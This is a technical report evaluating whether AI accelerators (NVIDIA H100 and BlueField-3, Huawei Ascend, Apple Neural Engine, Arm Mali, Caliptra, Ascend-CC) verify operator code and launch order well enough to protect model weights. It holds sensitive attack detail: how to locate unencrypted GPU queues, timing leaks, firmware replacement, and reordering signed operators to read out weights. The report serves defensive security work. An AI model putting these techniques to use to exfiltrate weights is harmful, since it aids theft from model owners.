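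According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, an administrator first enables the mode, which takes effect at the next reset. The driver in the confidential VM and the firmware on the GPU then agree on a shared secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which works even if others can read the messages. The exchange uses SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices and setting up encrypted sessions.

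On the H100, the driver and the GPU derive 44 session keys from this secret, according to Gu and colleagues. Six protect traffic with the GSP and six protect traffic with SEC2. The other 32 belong to the copy engines, which move data in and out of GPU memory. Each of the eight logical copy engines has four keys, because user programs and the operating-system kernel each use a separate key for each direction.

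Before any customer program runs, software in the confidential VM checks the GPU's attestation report against NVIDIA's reference values. Three of the five certificates in the chain come from the driver, so the software replaces the root certificate with a local copy in case a compromised driver has supplied a false one. It also queries an NVIDIA server to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. If every check passes, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

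According to an NVIDIA operations guide (2025), the driver sets this state. If anyone resets it to zero after attestation, the driver fails to load until the whole VM is reset. Attestation can therefore block use of the GPU as well as report on it, but only on the basis of firmware and configuration.

### Protected memory and encrypted transfers

In confidential mode, the GPU sets aside most of its memory as a protected region that the host cannot reach. Once a compute unit has accessed this region, any attempt it makes to access memory outside the region causes a fault. A malicious operator binary therefore can't write the weights into memory that the host can read, but it can still leave them in a result that the customer's software later exports.

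A firewall on the GPU also blocks the host from most of the control registers. Gu and colleagues tested it with a program that reads the whole 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time, which takes about 4.2 million reads. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value and 80.25% returned an error code. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error code, and 1,042 positions, or 0.02%, returned a non-zero value. NVIDIA does not document what most registers do, so Gu and colleagues could not tell whether these exposed positions are harmless.

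The GPU can't read the confidential VM's private memory, so they exchange data through a "bounce buffer" in shared memory. The sender encrypts the data and puts it in the buffer, and the receiver collects, checks and decrypts it. The host can see and change the buffer's contents, so the encryption has to detect changes as well as hide the data.

NVIDIA uses AES-GCM with 256-bit keys for this. For a message *m*, the sender computes

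*(c, t) = Enc(K, IV, m)*

where *K* is the session key, *IV* is a 96-bit value that changes with every message, *c* is the encrypted message and *t* is an authentication tag. The receiver calculates the tag again with its own copy of *K* and rejects the message if the two differ. It also keeps its own count of the IV instead of trusting the one from the sender. An attacker who records a valid message and sends it again later will fail, because the receiver's count has moved on.

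### How an operator binary gets to the GPU

When a CUDA program starts, the driver uses a copy engine to put the operator binary into GPU memory. To launch the operator, the driver prepares a small structure with the binary's address, the number of threads and other settings, and the GPU fetches the instructions from that address. Confidential computing does not change the earlier stages in PyTorch and the compiler.

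How confidential mode handles the binary is less certain, because the CUDA runtime and the part of the driver that runs inside the user's program are closed-source. Gu and colleagues wrote a small CUDA program, modified the open parts of the driver, and replaced the OpenSSL encryption library with a version that logged each call. They saw the driver fetch keys for the copy engines and for SEC2. They infer that the driver encrypts the binary with a copy-engine key and places it in a bounce buffer, from which the copy engine decrypts it into protected memory. The launch settings and arguments probably go to SEC2 encrypted. They call this "reasoned speculation" and list the security of the CUDA path as unknown.

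None of these steps checks the customer's signature, and there are three reasons to think that no such check exists. The first is that NVIDIA aimed for customers' existing code, including operator binaries, to run unchanged in confidential mode, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. Existing binaries generally have no customer signature for the GPU to verify, and the white paper describes no way to give the GPU a customer's public key.

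The experiments support this. Gu and colleagues compiled their test program to PTX, so the driver generated the machine code at run time. They also wrote a program to cause memory faults. The GPU ran both, and their account mentions no signing step.

Third, none of the keys belongs to a customer who signs code. The 44 they list are all temporary keys for communication between the confidential VM and the GPU, and the permanent keys in the attestation chain identify NVIDIA and its hardware.

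The closed-source firmware could still contain an undocumented check. A mandatory check would offer little protection, because it would have to accept machine code that the driver had just produced from an outsider's program. If the check is optional, customers can't use it until NVIDIA tells them how.

### Integrity in transit and proof of origin

NVIDIA's vocabulary can obscure this gap. The white paper calls the AES-GCM tag a "digital signature", and Gu and colleagues refer to "signed" commands that SEC2 verifies before executing them. Both mechanisms use a secret key shared by the sender and receiver, whereas a true digital signature uses a private key that only the signer holds.

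A valid tag on an operator binary shows that somebody with the session key sent those bytes and that nobody has changed them since, but not who wrote or approved the program. The driver inside the confidential VM encrypts whatever the customer's software passes to it, and the GPU accepts the result.

Suppose a developer installs a malicious package, such as the fake torchtriton of December 2022, inside a confidential VM. The package generates an operator binary that copies weights into an output buffer. The driver encrypts the binary correctly, the tag matches, and the GPU runs it. A signature check on the GPU could stop this attack if the signer kept the private key outside the VM and refused to sign the binary.

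Encryption in transit does prevent other attacks. An attacker who controls the host could otherwise swap the binary in the buffer or change it on the bus, but with encryption either change causes an error. That may be enough for a customer who trusts everything inside the confidential VM and nothing outside it. SL5's SI-7(15) goes further and requires an accelerator to check that code "is cryptographically signed before execution".

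### Does Blackwell depend on the CPU?

Thiergart writes in the SL5 Standard that on Blackwell both memory isolation and code verification "depend on a CPU TEE rather than being accelerator-controlled". This is partly right, but it groups together several mechanisms that work differently.

The claim is wrong for firmware, because the FSP starts from its own ROM and runs independently of the CPU. The chain of checks works the same way on a server without TDX or SEV.

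The GPU verifies the tag on incoming data, which shows that the data was not altered in transit. Calling this "code verification" overstates what NVIDIA provides for operator binaries, because any decision about which programs may run has to come from software in the confidential VM, and the CPU protects that software. A customer can add a signature check there, but NVIDIA's white paper does not describe one for operator binaries.

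The GPU's hardware enforces the firewall that isolates its memory, and the host can't lift it by writing to a register. But the host may be able to choose whether the GPU next starts in confidential-computing mode, since the Linux kernel documentation lists confidential computing among the settings that software can query and modify through the FSP. Changing the mode requires a reset, and Gu and colleagues report that SEC2 deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host regains access to it. So an attacker could start the GPU without protection, but could not remove the protection while weights are in memory. Customers would need to check the mode through attestation before sending the weights.

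The GPU depends on the CPU mainly to protect the session keys. The driver keeps its copies in the confidential VM's memory, where only the CPU's isolation hides them from the host. If that isolation fails, an attacker can encrypt their own binary with a genuine key, and the GPU will accept it. The confidential VM also has full rights to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that compromising the VM undermines the GPU's protection too, and cite several published flaws in both TDX and SEV-SNP, the current version of AMD's SEV. Under SL5, the accelerator should be a separate security domain that stays secure when the host does not, and NVIDIA's design only partly achieves this.

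### Physical attacks

NVIDIA's threat model covers some physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic physical attacks", such as placing a device on the PCIe or memory bus to record traffic, and exclude only "sophisticated" ones. Thiergart's statement that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks is therefore too broad for NVIDIA. Gu and colleagues give an idea of what "sophisticated" means: opening the chip package to probe its internal connections or the memory beside the processor. Published physical attacks include reconstructing models from bus traffic and observing GPUs through their electromagnetic emissions.

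The exclusion still matters for SL5, whose assumed attacker may gain physical access. NVIDIA doesn't claim that its GPUs would withstand such an attacker.

The links between GPUs are another weak point, because large models run on several GPUs at once. On eight-GPU Hopper systems, NVIDIA's "Protected PCIe" mode encrypts traffic with the CPU but not traffic between GPUs over NVLink, the fast link that connects them. This mode also requires a CPU with a TEE. Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote in August 2025 that Blackwell encrypts NVLink as well, for up to eight GPUs, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month list the Blackwell B200 only in single-GPU mode (NVIDIA, 2025).

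### Leaks around the encrypted channels

Gu and colleagues tested the encryption on a server with AMD processors and eight H100s, with one GPU assigned to a confidential VM. They logged the driver's traffic with the GPU and inspected shared memory from the host, where an attacker would be. They identified six kinds of data path and reported their findings to NVIDIA.

The clearest weakness is that the queue headers are unencrypted, so an attacker can reorder, repeat or drop the driver's calls to the GSP. The queues are also easy to find, because the driver keeps a table of their addresses in shared memory and the table's first entry is its own address. An attacker can scan memory page by page for a location that contains its own address, then follow the other entries to every element in the queues.

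An observer could estimate the size of a transfer through the GSP from its timing, without decrypting it. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 of these transfers over the lifetime of one VM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because the fixed overhead of the call took up most of it, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer.

SEC2 can decrypt and verify data but can't encrypt it, so its completion signals cross shared memory unprotected. SEC2 also erases GPU memory before reuse. Authentication tags prevent an attacker from changing the erase commands, but the attacker can tamper with the signal that the erasure is complete. In principle, the driver might then reuse memory that still holds old data, though Gu and colleagues did not demonstrate this.

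The queue that SEC2 uses to set up other channels has a similar gap. An attacker could point the queue to a different set of commands in shared memory, but SEC2 would probably reject them for lack of a valid tag. The channels SEC2 sets up are better protected. For unified memory, which moves data automatically between CPU and GPU, the driver creates 16 channels whose queues are in protected GPU memory. Each channel decrypts a batch of commands there before running it, so the host can't read or edit it.

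These findings are mostly about metadata. Gu and colleagues did not extract model weights or get a forged operator binary to run. The results apply to the H100 with two driver versions, and NVIDIA may have changed some of these paths since. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the queue metadata and making transfer durations less revealing.

### What the protection costs

Gu and colleagues did not measure how much confidential computing slows down a whole model. NVIDIA claims that inference reaches, at best, 98% of its normal performance. The slowdown probably depends on how much data crosses the bounce buffer, since data that stays in GPU memory needs no extra encryption.

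The mode also restricts what programs can do. NVIDIA disables the hardware performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. NVIDIA's operations guide lists other features that stop working, including splitting one GPU among several users and letting network cards write directly to GPU memory. It also describes CUDA's event timers as inaccurate in this mode. A compiler that uses those timers to pick the fastest operator binary may choose badly. This is another reason to compile on a separate machine, which SL5's rules for Weight Enclaves seem to require anyway.

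### What Rubin changes

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends confidential computing from the server to the rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 NVIDIA Vera CPUs and the connections between them. The system protects execution, memory and registers, and NVIDIA claims it performs nearly as well as it would without encryption.

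This should help with the unencrypted traffic between GPUs on Hopper. It doesn't make the accelerator independent of the CPU, because the Vera CPUs are inside the same domain. NVIDIA's description also doesn't mention checking signatures on customers' code. Without that check, Rubin would protect an operator binary in more places but still not verify where it came from.

### The five questions applied

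The driver is the only layer checked outside the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how the motherboard's firmware verifies the operating system's loader and kernel against stored certificates, many from companies such as Canonical, Red Hat and Microsoft. The kernel then checks the signatures of drivers as they load, and the confidential VM repeats most of this process for its own kernel and drivers. These checks cover only drivers that run in the kernel. The part of NVIDIA's driver that launches operator binaries runs as an ordinary library inside the user's program, so the customer has to protect it by other means.

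The changing IV prevents the host from replaying or reordering the encrypted messages on a channel, although this protection has gaps on some paths because the queue pointers are exposed. No component compares the sequence of operations with one the customer has approved, so software in the confidential VM can launch any binary, in any order and any number of times.

| Which code? | When does the check happen? | Which component performs it? | Whose key? | Against which attacker? |
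|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | At start-up | The GPU's root of trust, then each verified stage | NVIDIA's | Anyone who controls the host, but not someone who opens the chip |
| Driver (kernel part) | When it loads | The operating-system kernel of the host or the confidential VM | A signer whose certificate the platform stores | Someone who alters the driver file without controlling the kernel |
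| Operator binary: origin | Never, as far as is known | None | None | None |
| Operator binary: integrity in transit | On arrival, in confidential mode only | Probably a copy engine on the GPU | A session key shared with the confidential VM | The host or a device on the bus, but not software inside the VM |
| Launch order: replayed or reordered messages | On arrival, in confidential mode only | The GPU engine that receives the message | A session key shared with the confidential VM | The host, except where queue pointers are exposed |
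| Launch order: approved sequence | Never, as far as is known | None | None | None |

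## What do other AI accelerators check?

The data-path accelerator in NVIDIA's BlueField-3 can check a customer's signature on the programs it runs, which NVIDIA's GPUs apparently can't. BlueField-3 is a data-centre network card with its own processors, so this accelerator handles network traffic instead of AI models. Huawei's Ascend accelerators and Apple's Neural Engine also come with signature checks on some user code, but whoever controls the host's operating system can switch off or bypass them. This comparison doesn't cover Google's TPU, AWS's Trainium, AMD's Instinct, Intel's Gaudi, Microsoft's Maia or Qualcomm's Hexagon.

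### BlueField-3: signed programs on a network card

Programs reach the data-path accelerator (DPA) much as operator binaries reach a GPU. NVIDIA's *DPA Development* describes a compiler that produces code for the DPA and embeds it in an ordinary host program. When the host program runs, it creates a process on the DPA and loads the code into it. The DPA then runs a function when a network event triggers it or the host calls it.

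A malicious DPA program could, in principle, copy model weights out of a server without running anything on the GPU. The DPA can access any memory that the host has registered with the network card, including GPU memory, and can send data over the network.

With firmware version 32.38.3056, NVIDIA (2023) introduced a way for customers to restrict the DPA to programs they have signed. Setting it up takes several steps:

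1. The customer generates a 4,096-bit RSA key pair and sends the public key to NVIDIA's support team.
2. NVIDIA returns a signed configuration file that contains the key. By installing the file, the customer becomes the card's owner. This only works on a card that has no owner yet.
3. The customer generates a second key pair, puts the public key in a root certificate, signs the certificate's container with the ownership key and uploads it to the card.
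4. The customer uploads another configuration file, also signed with the ownership key, that turns the check on.
5. From then on, the customer signs each DPA program and attaches the signature and a chain of certificates.

Before allowing a program to run, NVIDIA's firmware on the card follows the certificates back to the stored root and verifies the signature. The signature covers a table *T* with the SHA-256 hashes of the whole program, its headers and each of its parts. For a short block of metadata *M*, the signing tool computes

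*s = Sign(sk, H(M, T))*

where *H* is SHA-512 and *sk* is the private key that matches the last certificate in the chain. The firmware can verify *s* with the public key in that certificate, then compare the hashes in *T* with the program it has received.

The card ships with the check off. Once it is on, the owner can lock the setting so that ordinary users of the machine can't override it, and NVIDIA strongly recommends doing so. An intruder with full control of the host would then need the ownership key to turn the check off or add a root certificate.

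This is close to what the SL5 Standard requires of an AI accelerator. It also fills a gap in the SL5 text, which has no procedure for giving a chip the customer's code-signing key. On BlueField, NVIDIA must sign the first ownership key, so a compromised host can't simply enrol its own. An attacker who has a signed file for another key could probably still claim a card that has no owner, which is a good reason to claim cards before putting them into service.

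The card also protects its own start-up. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, BlueField follows the same fuse-based pattern as the Open Compute Project's design.

### Limits of the BlueField check

It isn't entirely clear whether the check currently works. NVIDIA describes it as "supported at beta level", but the same document's list of limitations includes "DPA image-signing and signature-verification are not currently supported". The second statement appears under the heading "Toolchain", so it may apply only to the compiler. It may also be out of date. A separate NVIDIA tool, mlxdpa, does sign DPA programs. The quickest test would be to turn the check on and try to load an unsigned program.

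Customers also have to keep their signing keys off the host that loads the programs. NVIDIA's mlxdpa reads the private key from a file, but customers can use a signing server instead.

Withdrawing approval from a program seems difficult. The documented fields of the signed data don't include a program version number, and NVIDIA explains how to remove a root certificate but not how to revoke a single program or a lower certificate. If an approved program turns out to have a security hole, the owner may have to replace the root certificate and re-sign every program that depends on that certificate.

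Owners can also lock themselves out. Each configuration file they sign must either include the ownership key again or contain a setting that preserves it. Otherwise the card deletes the key and stops accepting files signed with it. NVIDIA advises owners who plan to give up a card to undo their changes first, because they can't afterwards.

The check works only for statically linked programs, which contain their libraries. This simplifies signing because one signature covers all the code. The restriction also suits a network card, where an administrator may install a few programs and leave them unchanged for months. It would be much harder to apply to a PyTorch job that generates operator binaries as it runs.

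Even when a program has a valid signature, the host decides when to call its functions and with what data. NVIDIA describes no way for the owner to approve a particular sequence of calls.

### Huawei Ascend: a check that root can switch off

Huawei's Ascend chips are AI accelerators used for both training and running models. Their AI Cores do matrix arithmetic, and their general-purpose processors, called AI CPUs, run operations that suit the AI Cores less well. Huawei documents a signature check for operators that run on the AI CPUs.

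Huawei's *NPU-based Environment Test* explains how developers can test their own communication operators, which exchange data between accelerators. When the service starts, the driver loads the package containing the operator onto the accelerator and, by default, verifies the package's signature. A newly compiled package has no signature, so Huawei instructs developers to turn verification off first.

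To do that, the developer must run two commands as root on the physical machine. The first makes the check configurable, and the second disables it. The developer then adds the package's name and path to a list of trusted packages, an ordinary text file on the host. Huawei warns that disabling verification creates a security risk and tells developers to make sure their operators are safe.

This check would stop a user without root access from loading an altered package. An attacker with root access can run the same two commands and edit the same file, so the check does not protect against the attack that SL5 assumes. Whether the host or the accelerator verifies the signature makes little difference here, because the host can turn the check off either way.

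The requirement to use the physical machine may still help in a cloud. Customers who have root access only inside their own virtual machines presumably can't disable the check for the whole server, although the cloud provider's administrators still could.

Developers may have an alternative to relying on Huawei's signature or running operators unchecked. Huawei's command-line tool for Ascend has a setting named `custom-op-secverify-cert`, and the name suggests that a customer can install a certificate and have the driver verify operators against it. If so, a company could sign its own AI CPU operators and leave verification on. To resist an attacker with root access, the accelerator would also have to prevent root from replacing the certificate or changing the verification mode.

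Huawei's instructions don't mention AI Core operators, which do most of a model's arithmetic. A check limited to AI CPU packages would leave out most of the code that SL5 is meant to cover. A company that wants to rely on the check should ask Huawei whether it covers AI Core operators.

Such a check can fail in another way on Huawei's Atlas 500, a small AI computer for use outside data centres. Huawei Cloud's *Graph::SetPublicKeyForSignatureEncryption* documents a function that gives the computer a public key for checking shared libraries before they load on the device side. The developer signs each library with RSA and SHA-256 and puts the signature in a file next to the library on the host.

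The function must run before the host program sets up its processing graph, and the host program supplies the key. An attacker who controls that program can supply a different public key and sign a malicious library with the matching private key. The signature would verify, and the device would accept the library. BlueField avoids this problem by accepting new root certificates only from the card's owner.

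Huawei also signs the driver and firmware for Ascend. Huawei's *驱动和固件版本回退失败,报错The software signature verification failed* (2024) describes a signature error that customers received when they tried to return to an earlier version. The solution was to install version 22.0.3 or later, run a command to enable a different signature format, and try again. Either an installer on the host or a check on the chip could produce this error, so the case doesn't show which one verifies the firmware.

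### Apple's Neural Engine: the operating system decides

Apple's Neural Engine is the AI accelerator in the company's computer and phone chips. ANE Guide's *Security and isolation*, a third-party guide based on reverse engineering, compares the engines in the M1 and the much later M5. It finds that the operating-system kernel, which runs on the CPU, decides which programs may use the engine.

The kernel driver makes three checks before it submits a program. It verifies the compiled program's signature against the root that Apple uses for other software. It checks the model file on disk against the system's list of trusted files, and connects the copy in memory to that file so that nobody can swap the contents after the check. Finally, it compares the app's code-signing identity with that of the program already on the engine, which prevents one app from attaching to another's program.

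The engine's firmware then checks only that the program has a valid structure, for instance that its sections don't overlap. It computes no hashes and relies on the kernel to have verified the signature. If an attacker takes over the kernel, the engine cannot detect an unsigned program.

The evidence for the signature check is indirect. ANE Guide cites a link to Apple's cryptography library and the name of a function in the driver, which is weaker evidence than seeing the driver reject an unsigned program. The chapter also doesn't explain who signs a model that an app has just compiled. The answer would be useful because Apple, like PyTorch, must somehow handle code that did not exist when the app was published.

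On the M5, Apple has added a barrier between the kernel and the engine. Programs run inside a secure component that can access only specified memory regions, and the kernel communicates with it through one narrow channel. The M1 contains much of the code for this but doesn't use it. The guide does not report that Apple has moved the signature check behind the barrier.

Signed programs can still leak information to each other. On the M1's Neural Engine, a small matrix multiplication took a median of 152 microseconds when the engine was idle and 355 microseconds when another process was using it. One program could therefore send a message to another by switching a heavy load on and off. ANE Guide estimates the capacity at 20 to 50 bits per second, so sending a 256-bit encryption key would take between 5 and 13 seconds. That estimate is optimistic, because the longest message in the test was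 16 bits, sent at 2.5 bits per second, and the receiver got 14 of the bits right.

Model weights are far too large for this route. No data leaked directly either. Three processes ran different models at the same time, and all 9,000 results were correct.

### Arm Mali: unsigned firmware

Some GPUs don't even check their firmware. Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones and small computers, each contain a microcontroller that schedules work and manages memory. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) reports that the operating system loads the microcontroller's firmware from an ordinary folder without any cryptographic check.

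An earlier attack called MOLE exploited this gap. An attacker who controls the operating system replaces the firmware as the GPU starts. The malicious firmware can then access memory that the GPU's trusted execution environment is supposed to protect, and copy data out at more than 40 megabytes per second. At that speed, copying the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would take about six minutes. The firmware can also change a model's results, for example by flipping a classification.

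Hasan proposes moving the check to the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm CPU, which even the operating system can't alter. The manufacturer signs each firmware image along with a description that includes its version number. The operating system still finds the file and passes it to the monitor, which verifies the signature, rejects old versions, and locks the memory before the GPU can use the firmware. Because the monitor does these steps as one operation, an attacker can't replace the firmware between the check and the start.

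The rule against old versions needs a correction. As written, it accepts an image only if its version is higher than the last one accepted:

*v(new) > v(last)*

Taken literally, this condition would make the device reject its current firmware at the next start. The condition should be *v(new) ≥ v(last)*, so that the device can load the same version repeatedly but never an older one.

Hasan tested the design only in software, using Google Colab, a cloud service for running code, to simulate the secure monitor and firmware loading. The simulation rejected altered images and blocked later attempts to overwrite the firmware. Verification took 1.34 milliseconds on average. These results support the logic of the design, but the memory lock was also simulated, and neither the lock nor the timing has been shown to carry over to a real device.

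FAARM would not meet SL5's firmware rule, which requires the accelerator to do the checking, because its secure monitor runs on the CPU. Hasan assumes that the monitor has no vulnerabilities. FAARM also does not check operator binaries. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs verify their firmware on the chip, so Hasan overgeneralises in describing the firmware gap as a problem for cloud accelerators too.

### Caliptra: a shared root of trust

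Chip companies can use CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* instead of designing their own firmware checks. Caliptra, now at revision 2.1, covers processors, GPUs, network cards and storage devices. CHIPS Alliance publishes both the circuit design and the firmware, so outsiders can inspect them, and intends companies to use the code without modification.

Caliptra reports the surrounding chip's boot measurements in attestations signed with keys derived from secrets unique to each chip. The measurements include configuration as well as code, because a chip with genuine firmware may still be unsafe. For example, if its debugging functions are enabled, an operator may be able to read a customer's unencrypted data.

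The core of Caliptra authenticates its own firmware and takes measurements that the rest of the chip can use to detect changes elsewhere. An optional subsystem or a separate chip handles updates and recovery after an attack. CHIPS Alliance wants the manufacturer to vouch for the firmware and the device's owner to control which updates the device receives, and it suggests verifying a signature from each. NVIDIA's GPUs have no such signature for the customer.

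The required boot measurements don't include operator binaries, which arrive after boot. A chip designer could perhaps have the accelerator's firmware report a hash of each binary through Caliptra. This would help with SL5's continuous attestation, but it wouldn't stop any binary from running.

Caliptra's threat model is stricter than those of most products here. It includes attackers who measure a chip's power use (power analysis) or electromagnetic emissions, or who disturb its power supply to make it skip a check (fault injection). It excludes attacks that involve opening the package. For the most valuable secrets, CHIPS Alliance assumes that the attacker already controls all the chip's changeable software, including Caliptra's own. But the countermeasures against power analysis and fault injection are only strongly recommended, so two chips with Caliptra may differ in how well they resist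 these attacks.

### The products compared

The table is current as of October 2026 and gives the date of the evidence where there is one. "Not researched" means the function may or may not exist.

| Product | Firmware signatures | Attestation | Isolation from the host | Signature check on user code | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | Verified by the GPU | Yes | In confidential-computing mode | None known | 2025 |
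| NVIDIA BlueField-3 DPA | Start-up code verified by the card | Not researched | Limited: a host process manages the DPA's memory | Yes, by the card's firmware with the customer's key; beta; off by default, but the owner can lock it on | 2023 for the release; manual undated |
| Huawei Ascend | Verified at installation; start-up not researched | Not researched | Not researched | AI CPU packages only, as far as is known; on by default, but root can switch it off | 2024 for firmware; operator guide undated |
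| Huawei Atlas 500 | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Shared libraries, with a key that the host program supplies | Undated |
| Apple Neural Engine | Verified by the wider chip's secure boot | Not researched | Secure component on the M5 | Yes, by the operating-system kernel | Undated |
| Arm Mali | None, according to Hasan | Not researched | Yes, but malicious firmware can bypass it | Not researched | 2025 |
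| Caliptra (a design for use in other chips) | Caliptra verifies its own; the rest depends on the chip | Yes, for boot code and configuration | Depends on the chip | Not part of the boot measurements | Revision 2.1, undated |
| Google TPU, AWS Trainium, AMD Instinct, Intel Gaudi, Microsoft Maia, Qualcomm Hexagon | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | None |

### Could a data-centre GPU do what BlueField does?

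BlueField is strong evidence that on-device checks of customer code are possible. NVIDIA already has a procedure for enrolling customers' keys, a format for signed programs, and firmware that verifies them. Its GPUs also have security processors that verify signatures at every start. Adapting the key enrollment procedure looks easier than the rest of the work.

Controlling how code enters the chip would be harder. A DPA program arrives through a specific request to create a process, so the firmware can check it then. On a GPU, the same copy engines move both operator binaries and data, so a program could copy unsigned code into memory as data and launch it. To prevent this, the GPU would have to keep verified code in a protected part of memory and execute code only from there.

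How often a GPU checked its code would greatly affect its speed. The matrix multiplication in Hugging Face's PyTorch tutorial usually took about 580 microseconds. If a GPU needed 1.34 milliseconds to verify a binary, as in Hasan's emulation, checking before every launch would make each multiplication take more than three times as long. Checking once at loading would add only about 0.13 microseconds per multiplication over 10,000 launches. Timings on a real GPU would differ, but the comparison strongly favours checking at loading.

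A company that serves a finished model with a few fixed matrix shapes could sign its operator binaries much as a BlueField owner signs network programs. But researchers would have a strong incentive to turn the check off, as Huawei instructs developers to do when they test a new operator.

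## Why is a signature on each operation not enough, and what would be?

Even if NVIDIA's GPUs had BlueField-3's check and refused any operator binary without the customer's signature, a compromised host could still choose which approved binaries to launch, in what order, on what data and how often. Those choices can be enough to steal model weights, and Thiergart writes in the SL5 Standard that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it.

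### Three approved operations

Take one layer of a neural network whose weights form a matrix *W* with *d* rows and *m* columns. Three signed operator binaries process it:

1. Unpack decompresses *W* into a work buffer *B* in the accelerator's memory.
2. Multiply reads an input *x* (a row of *d* numbers), multiplies it by the matrix in *B*, and writes the *m* results over the first row of *B*.
3. Export copies *m* numbers, starting at an address that the host supplies, into memory that the host can read.

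If they run in this order, the host receives *xW*, the layer's intended output. If the host launches Export before Multiply, *B* still holds the unpacked weights, and the host receives the first row of *W*. It can then advance the address by one row and repeat until it has the whole matrix, with every signature still valid.

The host can also attack without reordering the operations. Multiply overwrites only the first row of *B*, so Export can still fetch the other rows if the host changes the address. The host can also choose the input *x* = (1, 0, …, 0), which makes the product *xW* equal to the first row of *W*. Matrix multiplication usually handles many inputs at once, so a host that supplied the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) could get all of *W* from one multiplication.

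A complete model is harder to read out this way because the input passes through many layers with non-linear steps in between. But a host that can launch a single layer alone avoids this difficulty. On a GPU in normal mode, an attacker who controls the host can launch layers this way. On an H100 in confidential-computing mode, the driver inside the confidential VM issues the launches, so an attacker would first have to compromise the VM.

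### What has to be authenticated besides the code

A check that stopped these attacks would have to cover the order of the launches, their arguments and the memory addresses they use. For launch number *i*, let *b(i)* be the hash of the binary, *q(i)* its settings, such as matrix sizes and the number of threads, and *p(i)* the addresses it reads and writes. The accelerator could keep a running hash

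*T(i) = H(T(i−1), b(i), q(i), p(i))*

that starts from a fixed value *T(0)*. If the host drops, repeats, swaps or alters a launch, every later value changes. The customer works out the expected final value in advance, and the accelerator releases the output only if its own value matches. The comparison has to happen before the output leaves the chip, or it will only document the theft.

Real workloads complicate this scheme. Software allocates memory as it runs, so the same program may use different addresses each time, and the customer would have to approve positions within a reserved region instead of fixed addresses. A language model runs once for every token (a word or part of a word) it generates, and the number of tokens in an answer isn't known in advance, so the approved sequence needs a loop with an upper limit. GPUs also process several queues of work at once, so the customer may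 have to approve a graph of dependencies, where some launches can run in either order.

Fixing the order and the addresses also determines most of the inputs, and only the user's prompt can still vary. A layer in the middle of a model reads what the previous layer wrote, so the host can't feed it an identity matrix. The answers still carry some information about the model, and an attacker with enough of them could train a copy. No check on the sequence would prevent this, because it depends on what the service is allowed to reveal.

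A signature on each operation also doesn't cover data that an earlier program left in memory. *sNPU*, by Feng, Feng and colleagues, cites LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability in Apple, AMD and Qualcomm products that lets a program extract information about somebody else's model from the accelerator's small local memory. LeftoverLocals attackers run their own program, but an approved binary that happens to read memory before writing to it could extract leftover data for a hostile host. A full check therefore has to account for what is in memory when each operation starts.

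Park and Lin (2023) offers a precedent for fixing a workload in advance, on mobile GPUs. A cloud server runs the GPU's software but has no GPU, so it sends each interaction to the real chip, which sits inside a TEE on the user's device, and logs it. The TEE then replays the log without the cloud. The method suits a device that runs the same few models repeatedly, since any new workload needs a new recording. It also relies on the TEE to replay the log faithfully, whereas the goal at SL5 is for the accelerator to stay secure even when the host is compromised.

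### Ascend-CC takes the CPU out of the trusted base

*ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the accelerator should protect itself. The design is for Huawei's Ascend neural processing units (NPUs) that are mounted on a separate card from the CPU. It requires no trust in the host, not even in a TEE on the host's CPU. By contrast, Gu and colleagues write that NVIDIA's confidential computing "cannot operate independently" of a CPU TEE. The SL5 Standard gives Ascend-CC as its main example of how a chip could prevent composition attacks.

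In the threat model of Dhar and colleagues, the host can insert its own tasks, remove or reorder the customer's tasks, and change the pointers a task uses to find its data. Encrypting the model on its way to the chip would not stop this, because the host would manipulate the model after the chip had decrypted it.

The first defence is memory isolation under the accelerator's control. The host's software allocates memory on the accelerator as usual and writes the encrypted model to it, including the weights and the operator binaries. The accelerator then blocks the host's access to that memory before decrypting the contents, because otherwise the host could briefly read the weights. Dhar and colleagues call this delegation, since the host hands the memory over and can't take it back while it holds secrets.

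The second is task attestation. It uses message authentication codes (MACs), tags that only someone with a particular secret key can compute. The MACs cover the operator binaries, the addresses of those binaries and the order in which they run. In simplified form, they protect a list

*(b(1), a(1)), (b(2), a(2)), …, (b(n), a(n))*

where *b(i)* is a binary and *a(i)* is the place in memory where the accelerator should find it. Firmware on the accelerator checks the tasks that the host submits against these codes. If the host swapped Multiply and Export, the order would no longer match, and an inserted task would have no place in the list. Including the address matters because the host could otherwise leave the approved binary untouched and direct the chip to other code.

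The list is shorter than the one derived from the example above. It leaves out the pointers to the data, for which Dhar and colleagues rely on the memory rules. Those rules should prevent a task from writing secrets into memory that the host can read, but it is less clear that they would catch a pointer changed to another address within protected memory, for instance from a result to a row of weights. If the accelerator encrypts all output for a legitimate recipient, such a change would give the host only ciphertext, but it might give the recipient some of the weights. That is serious when the model and the data belong to parties who don't trust each other, the situation Ascend-CC is designed for.

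Dhar and colleagues built a prototype on the Ascend 910A, a data-centre chip, and tested it with large language models including Llama 2 and Llama 3. They describe the overhead as minimal and report that the AI software needed no changes. A low overhead is plausible here because the chip decrypts the weights once and then uses them for many requests.

The measurements cover only inference. Training also changes the weights, saves copies of them at intervals, and exchanges data between many chips, so its overhead could be quite different. The security analysis is an informal argument about each attack, not a proof. The design also blocks the accelerator's debugging commands, since the host could use them to read protected memory. Engineers would have to debug their programs elsewhere, without the protected weights.

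### What a vendor would have to build

An AI company could not add Ascend-CC to the accelerators it already owns. The firmware would have to compare each task with the approved list, and NVIDIA's GPUs, for example, run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Most of the Ascend-CC team worked at Huawei, which makes the Ascend accelerators.

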